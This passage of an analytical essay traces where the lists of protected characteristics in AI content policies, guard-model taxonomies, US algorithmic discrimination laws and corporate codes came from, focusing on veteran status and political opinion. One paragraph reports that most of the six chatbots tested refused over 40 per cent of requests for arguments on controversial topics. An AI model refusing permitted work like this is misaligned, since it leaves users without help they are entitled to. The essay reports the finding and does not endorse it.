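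The first entry is the clearest sign that the list came from employment law. Federal law protects workers from age discrimination only once they turn 40, so an employer has a reason to write "40+" in its staff rules. The number makes little sense in a chatbot filter. Read literally, it would cover a man of 45 mocked for his age but not a girl of 15, although teenagers are surely bullied online more often.

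The entry on leave is just as out of place. A manager might punish an employee for requesting parental leave, but strangers on the internet don't harass people for it. The category also forbids promising someone a benefit or threatening to retaliate depending on how they respond to harassment, which is something a boss can do to a subordinate.

Ghosh and colleagues come close to naming the source. They say they separated harassment from hate to match NVIDIA's "organizational values for the protected characteristics under this category". According to their ethics statement, the people who labelled the data signed an acknowledgement in line with the organisation's "existing Anti-Harassment Policy and Code of Conduct". NVIDIA is also headquartered in California, where the Labor Code stops employers from controlling their staff's "political activities or affiliations", a phrase almost identical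 to the one in the dataset.

The list most likely comes from NVIDIA's own harassment policy, though a lawyer's template would contain much the same entries. In either case, veteran status entered an AI taxonomy directly from personnel documents, not through a platform's hate-speech policy.

The same taxonomy's description of hate has a shorter list, which includes color, religion, national origin, sexual orientation, disability and caste but not veterans. The two lists may differ so much because NVIDIA adapted the format of these descriptions from Meta's Llama Guard filter.

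Another clause in the hate category could bring veterans back in. It rules out prejudice against any group protected by the law of Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States "or any other country". Read literally, this covers veterans, whom American law protects, and members of political parties, whom many countries protect. To apply the clause properly, a filter would have to account for every country's discrimination law.

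### How much work the harassment list did

The list probably had little effect on the labels. Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labelled the data, and at least three of them looked at each item. Their guidelines described the categories, so they probably saw the list of characteristics or something close to it. But they were told to judge a text by its tone and context, not by individual words.

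The harassment category also covers bullying and rude, insulting or demeaning comments towards any individual, so abuse of veterans would count as harassment even if the list didn't mention them. An example is a message that calls a man a worthless ex-soldier.

The list could also influence the guard models through their prompts, the instructions a model receives with the text it checks. Ghosh and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with three different prompts. One gave the names of the core categories, and another gave the names of all the categories. Only the third included the full descriptions, which contain the words "Military or veteran status".

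| Prompt | Average score | Average score after training on refusals as well |
|---|---|---|
| Names of core categories | 0.787 | 0.813 |
| Names of all categories | 0.803 | 0.808 |
| Core categories with full descriptions | 0.793 | 0.812 |

The scores are averages over standard tests of harmful content, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The descriptions hardly changed the scores and made training about five times slower. The researchers suspect that Llama 3.1 had already learned what most of the categories meant. They used the prompt with names alone for their main model, so its instructions never included the list of characteristics.

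Another version, which NVIDIA also trained to keep conversations on topic, seems to have used the full descriptions. It scored 0.816, the highest average among the models trained on NVIDIA's own labels. The gain probably came from the additional training data, since the descriptions had made so little difference on their own.

NVIDIA designed the dataset for commercial use, and the paper prints the prompts in full. A company building its own filter can therefore copy the harassment description word for word, including its references to the age of 40 and protected leave.

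### Google's rules for people who use its AI

LaMDA's rules were for researchers and described how the model should behave. A year later, Google gave its customers a separate document, the *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), dated 14 March. It banned content that "promotes or encourages hatred" and content that could have "unfair or adverse impacts", especially impacts related to "sensitive or protected characteristics".

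That second ban closely follows the sentence in the AI Principles and LaMDA's rule, with "unfair or adverse" in place of "unjust". Unlike those texts, the policy doesn't list any of the protected characteristics it refers to, so a user could not tell whether veterans counted.

The ban was also so broad that it could cover writing Google can't have meant to prohibit. An essay in favour of raising the retirement age may well have adverse effects on people because of their age, and a report that recommends closing a religious school may well have them because of religion.

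Google's current *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, dated 17 December 2024, no longer contains the sentence. It bans generating "hatred or hate speech", along with harassment, bullying and the incitement of violence, but doesn't list the groups that hate speech can target. It allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes, much as YouTube does.

In under three years, Google went from thirteen named characteristics in a research paper to an unexplained reference in a policy, and then to no reference. YouTube kept its list throughout. If somebody uses Google's AI to write a script that compares veterans to vermin, the AI policy leaves open whether that is hate speech, but a video of the script uploaded to YouTube would clearly be hate speech under YouTube's policy.

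Google hasn't explained the difference. A platform has practical reasons to be specific, since it has to justify each removal to the person who uploaded the work. An AI developer can train a model to decline a request, and the user may never learn which rule led to the refusal.

### What other developers name

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* gives the best overall picture of AI developers' policies as they stood in the first half of 2024. Its researchers read 16 policies line by line from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Mistral, and recorded every risk the policies mentioned. They left out Microsoft and Amazon, whose policies they considered too general to help.

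The researchers found twenty protected characteristics across the 16 policies. Veteran status was not among them, so none of the policies mentioned it unless the researchers missed something. Political opinion isn't listed by name either, though "beliefs" might cover it.

American employment law seems to have influenced some of the policies. The twenty include color, pregnancy status and genetic information, all grounds that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces. But the Commission does not enforce protections for veteran status. Two other entries, "social behaviors" and "predicted personality", closely resemble the European Union's AI Act, which restricts scoring people on their social behaviour or predicted personality.

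In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) collected the policies of six chatbots on 8 January 2024 and found that only two, from Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere, named any characteristics in their rules on hate speech.

Cohere named ten protected categories, including disease. Apart from small differences in wording, they match the ten on Twitter's first list. Most of them are common, so the match could be a coincidence, but disease is rare outside the policies of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. If Cohere's drafter started from one of those lists, it did not include veteran status.

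The table brings the picture up to date where later versions are known.

| Developer and document | Characteristics | Veteran status |
|---|---|---|
| Google, LaMDA rules (2022) | Thirteen, as examples | Yes |
| Google, generative AI policy (March 2023) | Refers to them without naming any | No |
| Google, generative AI policy (December 2024) | None | No |
| NVIDIA, Aegis 2.0, harassment (2025) | Eighteen, as examples | Yes |
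| NVIDIA, Aegis 2.0, hate (2025) | Shorter list, plus any group the law protects | Not by name |
| Cohere (January 2024) | Ten, as examples | No |
| AI21 Labs and Inflection (January 2024) | None | No |
| Anthropic (June 2024) | Six, plus "any other identifying trait" | No |
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Eight, after "including" | No |
| OpenAI, usage policies (November 2026) | None | No |

Anthropic has changed its list the most. In June 2024 it banned promoting discrimination based on race, ethnicity, religion, nationality, gender, sexual orientation or any other identifying trait. The last phrase was broad enough to cover veterans. The current policy drops it, adds caste and disability, and changes "nationality" to "national origin", the term in American law, but doesn't name veterans. Whoever edited the list probably did so with some care, and either didn't think of veterans or didn't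 think they needed a mention.

A different law can produce a different list in the same document. Anthropic's policy also forbids abusive practices that exploit people based on "age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation". *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* quotes the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Anthropic's drafter evidently worked from the Act. As a result, the policy includes economic situation, which is closer to the treaty ground of property than anything in YouTube's list. This rule also covers age, which the policy's rule on discrimination omits.

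### Documents that describe how models should behave

Besides usage policies, some developers publish documents about what they want their models to do. Readers might expect these documents to follow LaMDA's example.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is one of them. It aims in part to protect OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm", which would give a drafter some reason to consider the groups that the law protects. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version had a rule headed "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups". Google had used the term "protected group" in its advertising rules twenty years before. The heading alone doesn't show whether veterans are such a group.

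OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026 and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argued that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A developer that takes this view has less need for long lists of any kind.

Anthropic moved in a similar direction. Its *Claude's Constitution* describes the values it wants its model Claude to have and plays a central part in training. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. The blogger learntechmaury writes in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* that its sources included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. The blogger found the new text virtually free of specific values by comparison.

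Anthropic's earlier constitution took its list of grounds from a human-rights document, while Google's rules for LaMDA started from YouTube's rules. During Anthropic's training, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. One principle, based on the Universal Declaration, asked for the answer that discriminated less on grounds such as language, political or other opinion, property and birth. These are the treaty grounds almost word for word, and they do not include veteran status. Both companies were American and were writing rules against unfair treatment by a chatbot, but Google's list included veterans because of the source it used.

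### Tests of how models treat veterans

A rule that names veterans doesn't show that a model treats them any differently, and the tests in these studies can't show whether it does. Google's safety score for LaMDA and NVIDIA's scores for its guard models each combine many kinds of harmful content, with no separate result for veterans.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave each of the six chatbots the same 28 prompts, which asked for arguments and Facebook posts on both sides of controversial questions. Most of the chatbots refused more than 40 per cent of the prompts. The topics included abortion, transgender athletes, systemic racism, colonialism and the power of white Protestants in the United States, but none concerned veterans. The results are also nearly three years old, and the chatbots have changed a great deal since.

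Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by giving a model pairs of job applications that are identical except for four years in the army, then comparing the ratings. Deciding what counts as bias would be harder, because American law forbids racial preference in hiring but often allows or encourages a preference for veterans. A model that consistently favoured former soldiers would fail a test of equal treatment, even though it would be doing roughly what Congress has encouraged employers to do since 1944.

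## Veteran status in US rules on algorithmic discrimination

Veteran status also entered American AI policy directly from discrimination law, rather than through a social media platform. The White House listed it in a 2022 document about automated systems, and Colorado put it in a statute in 2024. Both texts define algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful or unjustified differential treatment produced by an automated system. For example, a hiring program might mark down everyone who left school before 1985.

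### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. One of its five principles is that people should not face discrimination by algorithms. The office recommended that developers test their systems for disparities between groups and publish the results where possible. According to a summary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, many of the provisions reflected protections already in the Constitution or existing laws.

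The Blueprint defines algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of certain traits. The table lists those traits in the Blueprint's order, beside those in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024).

| Blueprint, 2022 | Colorado, 2024 | Existing law behind the item |
|---|---|---|
| "race, color" | Same | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
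| "ethnicity" | Same | No separate federal ground; overlaps with race and national origin |
| "sex", including pregnancy and childbirth | "sex" | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1978 |
| "gender identity", "intersex status" and "sexual orientation", as parts of sex | Not named | Title VII, as the Supreme Court read it in 2020; intersex status only by extension |
| "religion" | Same | Title VII |
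| "age" | Same | Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 |
| "national origin" | Same | Title VII |
| "disability" | Same | Rehabilitation Act of 1973; Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 |
| "veteran status" | Same | USERRA; VEVRAA; Colorado's housing law since 2022 |
| "genetic information" | Same | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 |
| | "limited proficiency in the English language" | Executive Order 13166 of 2000; case law on national origin |
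| | "reproductive health" | Probably Colorado's Reproductive Health Equity Act of 2022 |
| Any other classification the law protects | Any other classification that state or federal law protects | Everything else |

The Blueprint's list of protected categories is evidently based on American discrimination law. Its phrase about pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions comes from the 1978 amendment to Title VII, and the list ends with a catch-all for whatever else the law protects. It omits caste, immigration status and victims of violent events, all of which were on YouTube's list at the time. Google's researchers had copied YouTube's list into LaMDA's safety rules earlier in 2022, so veteran status entered two AI documents that year from separate sources.

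The Blueprint was meant to apply to housing, credit and health care as well as jobs, but the laws behind its veterans item, USERRA and VEVRAA, cover only employment. The main federal statutes on housing and lending, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, don't mention veterans. A lender whose software charged veterans more would have discriminated by the Blueprint's standard of "unjustified" treatment but might not have broken any federal law.

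### Two lists in one executive order

President Biden's *Executive Order on Further Advancing Racial Equity and Support for Underserved Communities* (February 2023) directed federal agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. Its definition of the term is nearly the same as the Blueprint's, but it covers "actual or perceived" traits and adds limited English proficiency.

The same order's definition of "equity" has a separate list of communities that have often been denied fair treatment. This list includes Black, Latino and Indigenous people, religious minorities, women and girls, LGBTQI+ people, disabled people and people in rural areas, but not veterans.

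The document's equity list, which names groups with a history of unfair treatment, omits veterans, but its list of classifications protected by law, a few lines away, includes them. This fits the view that veterans are on such lists because of the statutes and not because anyone judged them to be especially mistreated. However, this is only one document, and the equity list is a set of examples.

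Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued in October 2023, was meant to build on the Blueprint and the February order. President Trump revoked both orders on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Blueprint had no legal force, so it did not need to be revoked.

Two later orders weakened the law behind the list. In March 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 13166, the Clinton order on services for people with limited English, according to a memo from NECHE (2025), which accredits colleges in New England. In April he ordered agencies to deprioritise enforcing rules against disparate impact (Federal Register, 2025). These rules forbid practices that harm one group more than others, even unintentionally. The word "impacts" in the Blueprint's definition refers to this kind of harm. Neither order changed the laws on veterans.

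### Colorado's law of 2024

The definition had already spread to the states. Data & Society's *Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023) found that AB 331, a California bill of March 2023, had adapted it from Biden's order. AB 331, which failed, added reproductive health to the list. Colorado's list also includes that item, along with "actual or perceived" and limited English, so its drafters probably worked from AB 331 or a bill based on it. They listed the items alphabetically, so veteran status comes last before the catch-all.

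Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most businesses using the systems also had to assess each one every year, tell people when it was being used to help make a decision about them, and give reasons for an unfavourable decision. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

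The Colorado General Assembly replaced "unjustified" with "unlawful" in its definition of algorithmic discrimination, so treating veterans worse counted only if another law already forbade it. A landlord's screening software that rejected veterans would count, because Colorado had banned such discrimination in housing in 2022. A lender's software that charged veterans more would count only if it broke another law.

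Colorado's own law gives veterans limited protection. The Colorado Civil Rights Division, which enforces the state's Anti-Discrimination Act, marks veteran or military status "Housing Only" on its card of protected classes. A Colorado veteran turned down for a job has to rely mainly on USERRA, a federal law. As first printed, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) ended its list with other classifications protected "under the laws of this state", which suggested that state law covered every classification before it. An amendment from the Senate Judiciary Committee of the Colorado General Assembly (2024) added "or federal law", which made the wording more accurate for veterans, whose job protection is mainly federal.

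The housing law's definition of "veteran or military status", in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Revised Statutes 2025* (2025), covers current and former members of the United States forces, their reserves and the National Guard, except anyone with a dishonourable discharge. It does not cover a retired Russian conscript, whom YouTube's policy appears to protect. Like the employment laws, the housing law leaves room for favouring veterans. Landlords may still advertise housing for veterans and ask whether an applicant qualifies, according to *Veterans And Military Status In Fair Housing*, the General Assembly's summary of the 2022 act.

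Senate Bill 24-205 exempted chatbots that answer questions and make recommendations, provided that the developer had a usage policy against generating "discriminatory or harmful" content and the chatbot had no substantial part in any of the listed decisions. The policy didn't have to name any groups, so the exemption gave AI companies no reason to add veterans to their usage policies.

### Repeal and replacement

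The 2024 law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June. In April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

The old law seems to remain formally in place until its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. But Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer. Nobody else can enforce it. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended. The only American statute discussed here that names veterans in a definition of algorithmic discrimination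 has therefore probably never been used.

The new law has no list of protected characteristics and no definition of algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law also drops the duty to prevent such discrimination. Businesses must instead tell people when automated technology will influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to review the case.

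Anyone who suffers discrimination can sue under existing laws. The new law confirms that both the developer and the business using the software can be liable under state anti-discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide fault between them. A veteran whom tenant-screening software rejects because of his service can use this provision, because Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act protects him in housing. The Act doesn't help him if hiring software rejects him for the same reason, so he must rely on USERRA, which the new law doesn't change.

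The details were still unsettled in late 2026. Weiser's office issued interim draft rules on 6 October, keeping the January date, and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the hearing, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. xAI's lawsuit could also delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

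The federal government kept objecting to Colorado's old law after the state had replaced it. In July, two months after Polis signed the replacement, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

### California, Illinois and Texas

Three other states regulate discrimination by AI without naming veterans in the AI provision itself.

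The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. They forbid employers to use an automated system that discriminates on any basis protected by the Fair Employment and Housing Act, including military and veteran status.

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026 according to AI Law Tracker, to bar employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a class the Act protects at work. Those classes include unfavourable discharge and "military status", which the Act defines to cover veterans. The amendment also forbids using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. This could matter to veterans because many live near large bases, and a program could learn to mark down applicants from those areas without any data on military service.

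The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. It defines a protected class as a group that state or federal civil rights laws protect from discrimination, and lists race, color, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability as examples. Veteran status is not among them, so a veteran would have to argue that USERRA is a civil rights law. That argument is reasonable because USERRA's ban on discrimination reads much like Title VII's, although Congress placed USERRA among the laws on veterans' benefits.

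| Law | How it treats veterans | Can an unintended effect break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Names them | Only if another law forbids the effect |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Refers to state law, which covers them in housing | Depends on the law in question |
| California employment rules | Refer to the state's employment act, which covers them | Yes, unless the employer can justify it |
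| Illinois amendment | Refers to the Human Rights Act, which covers them | Yes |
| Texas | Leaves them out of its examples; may cover them through its general definition | No, the law requires intent |

The last column probably matters more to veterans than whether the law names them. Software is more likely to mark down an applicant for a four-year gap in civilian work, or for job titles it doesn't recognise, than to contain an instruction to reject former soldiers. USERRA's "motivating factor" test is better suited to a supervisor's prejudice than to unintended statistical bias. A veteran rejected because of such a gap or job title would have a stronger case in Illinois, whose amendment never uses the words "veteran status", than under the Colorado law that did.

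### What the words do in each kind of rule

YouTube's hate-speech policy protects veterans because it lists "veteran status", and without those words it would no longer forbid a video calling veterans vermin. Deleting the same words from Colorado's 2024 definition of algorithmic discrimination would have changed almost nothing, because the definition also covered every other classification protected by state or federal law. Colorado has since deleted the whole list, and its veterans can still sue over the same rejections under the same laws as before.

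A legislature that lists veterans in this way is describing existing liability, and the list is accurate as long as some law protects veterans. American law doesn't forbid insulting veterans as a group, so a platform that bans such insults is making a choice rather than describing a liability, even if the person who wrote its list copied it from another one.

Naming a group in a statute can still have practical effects. A company that had to assess its software under the 2024 law would probably have tested for discrimination based on the traits in the definition, and might not have checked other statutes for more. Large federal contractors could have tested for veteran status quite easily because they already invite applicants to say whether they are protected veterans, but most landlords and lenders have no such records.

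European drafters start from a list that does not include veteran status. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" the ones it names, which include political or any other opinion, property, birth, disability, age and genetic features. The EU's AI Act aims to protect the fundamental rights set out in the Charter, so a company that based its list on European law would include political opinion and property but would have to add veteran status itself.

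## Why political opinion and property are missing

No general federal statute protects private employees on the basis of political opinion or property, so a list copied from American employment law would omit both without anyone deciding to leave them out. Political opinion may also be missing for the better reason that people need to be able to attack political parties harshly, and Google had just had a year of bad publicity for stopping them.

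### Politics in American employment law

Whether an American employer can fire someone for their politics depends on who the employer is and where the job is. According to Senn's *Ending Political Discrimination in the Workplace* (2022), the First Amendment protects 20 million state and local government workers, and the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 protects over two million federal civil servants. Federal employment discrimination law does not cover the politics of the almost 140 million people in private jobs, about 86 per cent of the workforce. Nolo's *Can Employers Discriminate Based on Political Beliefs or Affiliation?* gave the same answer in March 2025.

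About half the states have their own laws, but these take several forms, so someone compiling a list of traits from them would not get the same item from each. Volokh's survey lists California, Colorado, Minnesota and Seattle among the places that protect political activities. Connecticut protects the exercise of First Amendment rights, New York's law appears under "recreational activities", and Montana's depends on whether the employer had reasonable job-related grounds for a dismissal.

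California's law matters most for Google. *California Labor Code Sections 1101-1106* (California Legislature, 2005) bars employers from adopting rules that stop employees from taking part in politics or that control their "political activities or affiliations". It also bars employers from threatening to fire people to make them follow a political line. Violating either ban is a crime, with a fine of up to $5,000 for a company. The first ban dates from 1937, according to *Labor Code section 1101*, so it applied to Google from its first hire.

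These sections ban certain actions by employers, but they don't add an entry to the list in the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's main employment discrimination law, so a drafter who copied that list would miss them. The harassment category in NVIDIA's safety dataset mentions political activity and affiliation, which shows that a drafter can still find these sections.

In California, *Senate Bill No. 238* (2021), introduced by Republican state senator Melissa Melendez, proposed adding political affiliation to the protected categories in the state's employment and housing law. The legislature had added veteran status to that law in 2013. The bill also proposed adding political belief to the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers how businesses treat customers. It died in February 2022.

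By contrast, the D.C. Council's *§ 2–1402.11. Prohibitions* forbids employers to discriminate on more than a dozen grounds, including political affiliation, personal appearance and homeless status, but not veteran status. A company that took its list from D.C. law would have included political affiliation and omitted veteran status, which federal law covers.

California also has a law about hatred, the Ralph Civil Rights Act of 1976, which gives people a right to be free from violence and threats of violence because of who they are. Mikkelson (1999), a deputy attorney general, listed the traits it named in *California's Civil and Criminal Laws Pertaining to Hate Crimes*: race, color, religion, ancestry, national origin, political affiliation, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability and position in a labor dispute. Veteran status is not among them. Google's list included veterans and omitted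 political affiliation, which is one more reason to think that its drafter worked from employment law rather than from the obvious local law on hatred.

### What Google's 2005 advertising rule allowed

Google's rule of May 2005, as Perrspectives quoted it, had three parts. The first listed nine protected characteristics and covered both ads and the websites they led to. The second covered only the text of ads and banned advocating against any person or organisation, "public, private, or protected", but generally allowed advertisers to disagree with or campaign against a candidate, party or public administration. In the third, Google promised to apply the standard to every advertiser, "whether we agree with their viewpoint or not".

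So whoever wrote the rule was thinking about politics and wanted to leave room for political attacks. After the dispute over a blog that insulted the Bush White House, they could hardly have avoided the subject. Adding political affiliation to the list would also have made the rule very hard to apply. A Democratic committee's website exists to campaign against Republicans, and a reviewer would have had to decide where that became advocacy against a protected group. If anyone at Google had proposed the addition, they would probably have met resistance.

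There is no evidence that anybody proposed it. The permission is an exception to the second part, the ban on attacking anyone in an ad, and doesn't qualify the list. It covers candidates, parties and administrations but doesn't mention the people who vote for them. Google could have let advertisers attack the Republican Party while refusing websites that called Republicans vermin. The exception doesn't show whether the drafter considered that possibility.

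Google's spokesperson spoke to The Nation about protected groups in the summer of 2004, but the earliest known evidence of the exception for politics is from May 2005. Some version of the list therefore probably came first, and whoever wrote the exception may have started with a list that already lacked political opinion. In that case, the exception shows that Google was content with the omission but doesn't explain why it happened. Nor does it explain the absence of property, which nobody was arguing about.

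Google's rule was awkward for politicians even without political opinion on the list. In 2007 the blog Perrspectives pointed out that John McCain, then running for president, had defended the ban on openly gay soldiers in language that, under Google's wording, advocated against a protected group. His campaign was still advertising on Google. The blog's author, Jon Perr, wanted Google to drop protected groups and ban only violence and obscenity. Adding political opinion would have created many more cases like McCain's, because almost every campaign website attacks the other side.

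Google made the promise of equal treatment more explicit in January 2008. ClickZ's *Political Attack Ads Seen on Google Despite Rules* quotes Google: "We permit political advertisements regardless of the political views they represent". Google thus let advertisers attack each other's politics and promised not to treat any advertiser worse because of their political opinions.

### Lists with a different source

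Google names political views in rules unrelated to American employment law. Google's *Personalized advertising*, like the AdSense rules, forbids targeting people by sensitive information such as their political affiliation or trade union membership. Its examples are close to the "special categories" of personal data whose use is restricted by Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and neither list includes veterans. The Article 9 categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and biometric data, health, and sex life or sexual orientation.

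Google's list includes trade union membership, which few Americans drafting a list from scratch would think of. The item probably came from the European Regulation, where it follows political and religious beliefs. Google also added criminal records and "negative financial status", such as a low credit rating.

The same page has a second list, which applies only in the United States and Canada. Advertisers there may not target ads for housing, jobs or credit by gender, age, parental status, marital status or ZIP code. Political affiliation is on the first list but not on this one, which covers the three areas where American discrimination law is strictest.

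Google applies a similar rule to ordinary advertisers. Its *Political affiliation in personalized advertising* policy treats political opinions, parties, campaigns and "engagement in political discourse" as sensitive. Anyone promoting such content has to use Google's ready-made audiences and can't upload their own customer lists.

The American software company Salesforce did much the same in its AI policy of August 2025. Customers may not use its AI to predict a person's protected characteristics or to categorise people by them. The examples include "racial or ethnic origin", political opinions, "religious or philosophical beliefs", trade union membership and "sex life", all of which are in Article 9 in nearly the same words. Salesforce also lists financial status, but not veteran status. It calls the listed traits protected characteristics, a term American employers use for a rather different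 set. The policy also bans exploiting people's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", a phrase from the EU's AI Act that Anthropic uses too.

A drafter can include both veterans and political opinion, though these European-style lists might suggest otherwise. Google's code of conduct for its suppliers lists both. The earlier version barred suppliers from discriminating on the basis of some twenty traits, including "religion, political affiliation, union membership, covered veteran status or body art". The newer version keeps all of these and adds immigration status, criminal history and any other status the law protects.

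In the earlier version, Google named its sources, which include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the US government's purchasing rules, and the code of the Responsible Business Alliance, an industry body formerly called the Electronic Industry Citizenship Coalition (EICC). Of these, the industry code explains the wording, and its successive versions show how the two grounds came to be listed together.

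A group of electronics manufacturers wrote the first version of the code in 2004. Version 4.0, EICC's *Electronic Industry Citizenship Coalition Code of Conduct* (2012), listed political affiliation and union membership but not veteran status. It cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and International Labour Organization standards. By version 5.1, in use in 2017 (EICC, 2017), the list also included "covered veteran status" and "protected genetic information", placed between union membership and marital status. Both phrases come from American law. "Covered veterans" is the term in VEVRAA, the statute on federal contractors.

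The veteran wording makes little sense in a code for factories worldwide. A Malaysian assembly plant almost certainly has no workers whom VEVRAA covers. American companies with federal contracts most likely wanted the industry's list to match their own obligations, though EICC's document history doesn't explain the change.

Version 8.0 of the Responsible Business Alliance's code (2024) still has both grounds. According to a note in the text, the provision was drafted in consideration of the ILO's Convention No. 111 on discrimination at work. That convention names political opinion but not veterans, so the note accounts only for the political ground. Electronics Watch, which monitors electronics factories for public buyers, bases its code on the human-rights treaties and ILO principles, and the code shows no sign of drawing on American statutes. Its list includes political affiliation, union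 membership and caste, but not veteran status.

Google's list of protected categories for its own staff, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index Alphabet July 2025* (2025), doesn't name political affiliation. The list also covers anything else the law protects, so in California the Labor Code's political protections still apply. On paper, though, Google requires more of a supplier in Penang on this point than of itself.

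| Document | Probable main source | Political views | Veterans | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advertising rule, 2005 | US employment lists | No | Yes | No |
| Google's code for its staff | US employment law | No | Yes | No |
| Google's personalised-advertising rule | European data-protection law | Yes | No | "Negative financial status" |
| Salesforce's AI policy, 2025 | European data-protection law and AI Act | Yes | No | "Financial status" |
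| EICC code, 2012 | International labour standards | Yes | No | No |
| Responsible Business Alliance code, 2024 | Labour standards plus US law | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google's supplier code | The electronics industry's code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electronics Watch code | Treaties and labour standards | Yes | No | No |

Different people probably wrote these documents, working from different texts. That explains the pattern better than a considered company view of who deserves protection, which would require Google to believe that political affiliation matters for another company's factory workers and an advertiser's mailing list, but not for its own engineers. The documents also serve different purposes. There can be good reason to keep people's politics out of a database but not to shield their politics from insult, so the advertising and data rules might differ even if the same careful drafter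 had written both.

### Criticising parties and serving their supporters

The case for leaving political opinion out of a hate-speech policy is strong. Parties compete for power over everyone else, so voters need to be able to say that a party is corrupt, stupid or dangerous, and that its supporters are foolish to back it. YouTube's policy forbids calling a protected group mentally deficient. If political opinion were a protected attribute, a comedian who called the other side's voters idiots could break that rule, as could much of what is said in every election campaign.

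A list that protects political opinion protects all political opinions, including Nazism. A platform could exclude the extreme ones, but then its moderators would have to decide which parties were acceptable. Governments would take a close interest in those decisions, particularly if their own supporters wanted protection.

Platforms could treat political opinion as they already treat religion. YouTube lets people criticise Islam or the Catholic Church but not call for violence against Muslims or Catholics. People can give up religious beliefs, just as they can political ones, and some churches have a great deal of political power. Senn makes a similar argument about employment law, calling political affiliation religion's "companion" or "sister" characteristic. AppLovin, which places ads in apps, already includes political association in its ban on hate speech.

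The comparison is partly right, but it is harder in politics to separate a belief from the people who hold it. Telling people not to vote for a party usually involves saying something about its voters. The ICCPR also lists political opinion as a ground of discrimination but omits it from its article on incitement.

California's Ralph Act takes a narrower approach. It lists political affiliation, but under the California Legislature's *CA Civ Code § 51.7* (2024), speech alone is enough for a lawsuit only if it threatens violence against a specific person or group, they reasonably fear that violence, and the speaker seems able to carry it out. A platform that followed this model would remove a threat to burn down a party activist's house but leave up any amount of abuse about the activist's opinions. Most people would probably accept that, but a general ban on threats would have the same result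 without a list of protected categories.

None of this applies when a company or its software decides how to treat somebody. A hiring program that marks down an applicant for volunteering for the Republicans does not protect free debate. Neither does a chatbot that writes a worse cover letter for a user who mentions canvassing for Labour. People can still criticise either party while these systems treat its supporters the same as everyone else.

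Treaty law supports including political opinion. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights reads "political or other opinion" to cover both holding and not holding an opinion, as well as belonging to a party or a trade union. It says, for example, that nobody should have to declare allegiance to a party to get food aid. The treaty binds states, but a public agency that used a chatbot to handle food aid applications would face much the same question.

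Many people also worry about this kind of treatment. In a 2020 survey that Senn cites, 32 per cent of American workers feared losing their job or missing out on opportunities if their political opinions became known. The figure was 28 per cent for Democrats, 31 for independents and 38 for Republicans. The survey didn't measure how often employers discriminate, but software that reads a person's CV, or remembers months of their conversations, can often predict fairly well how they vote.

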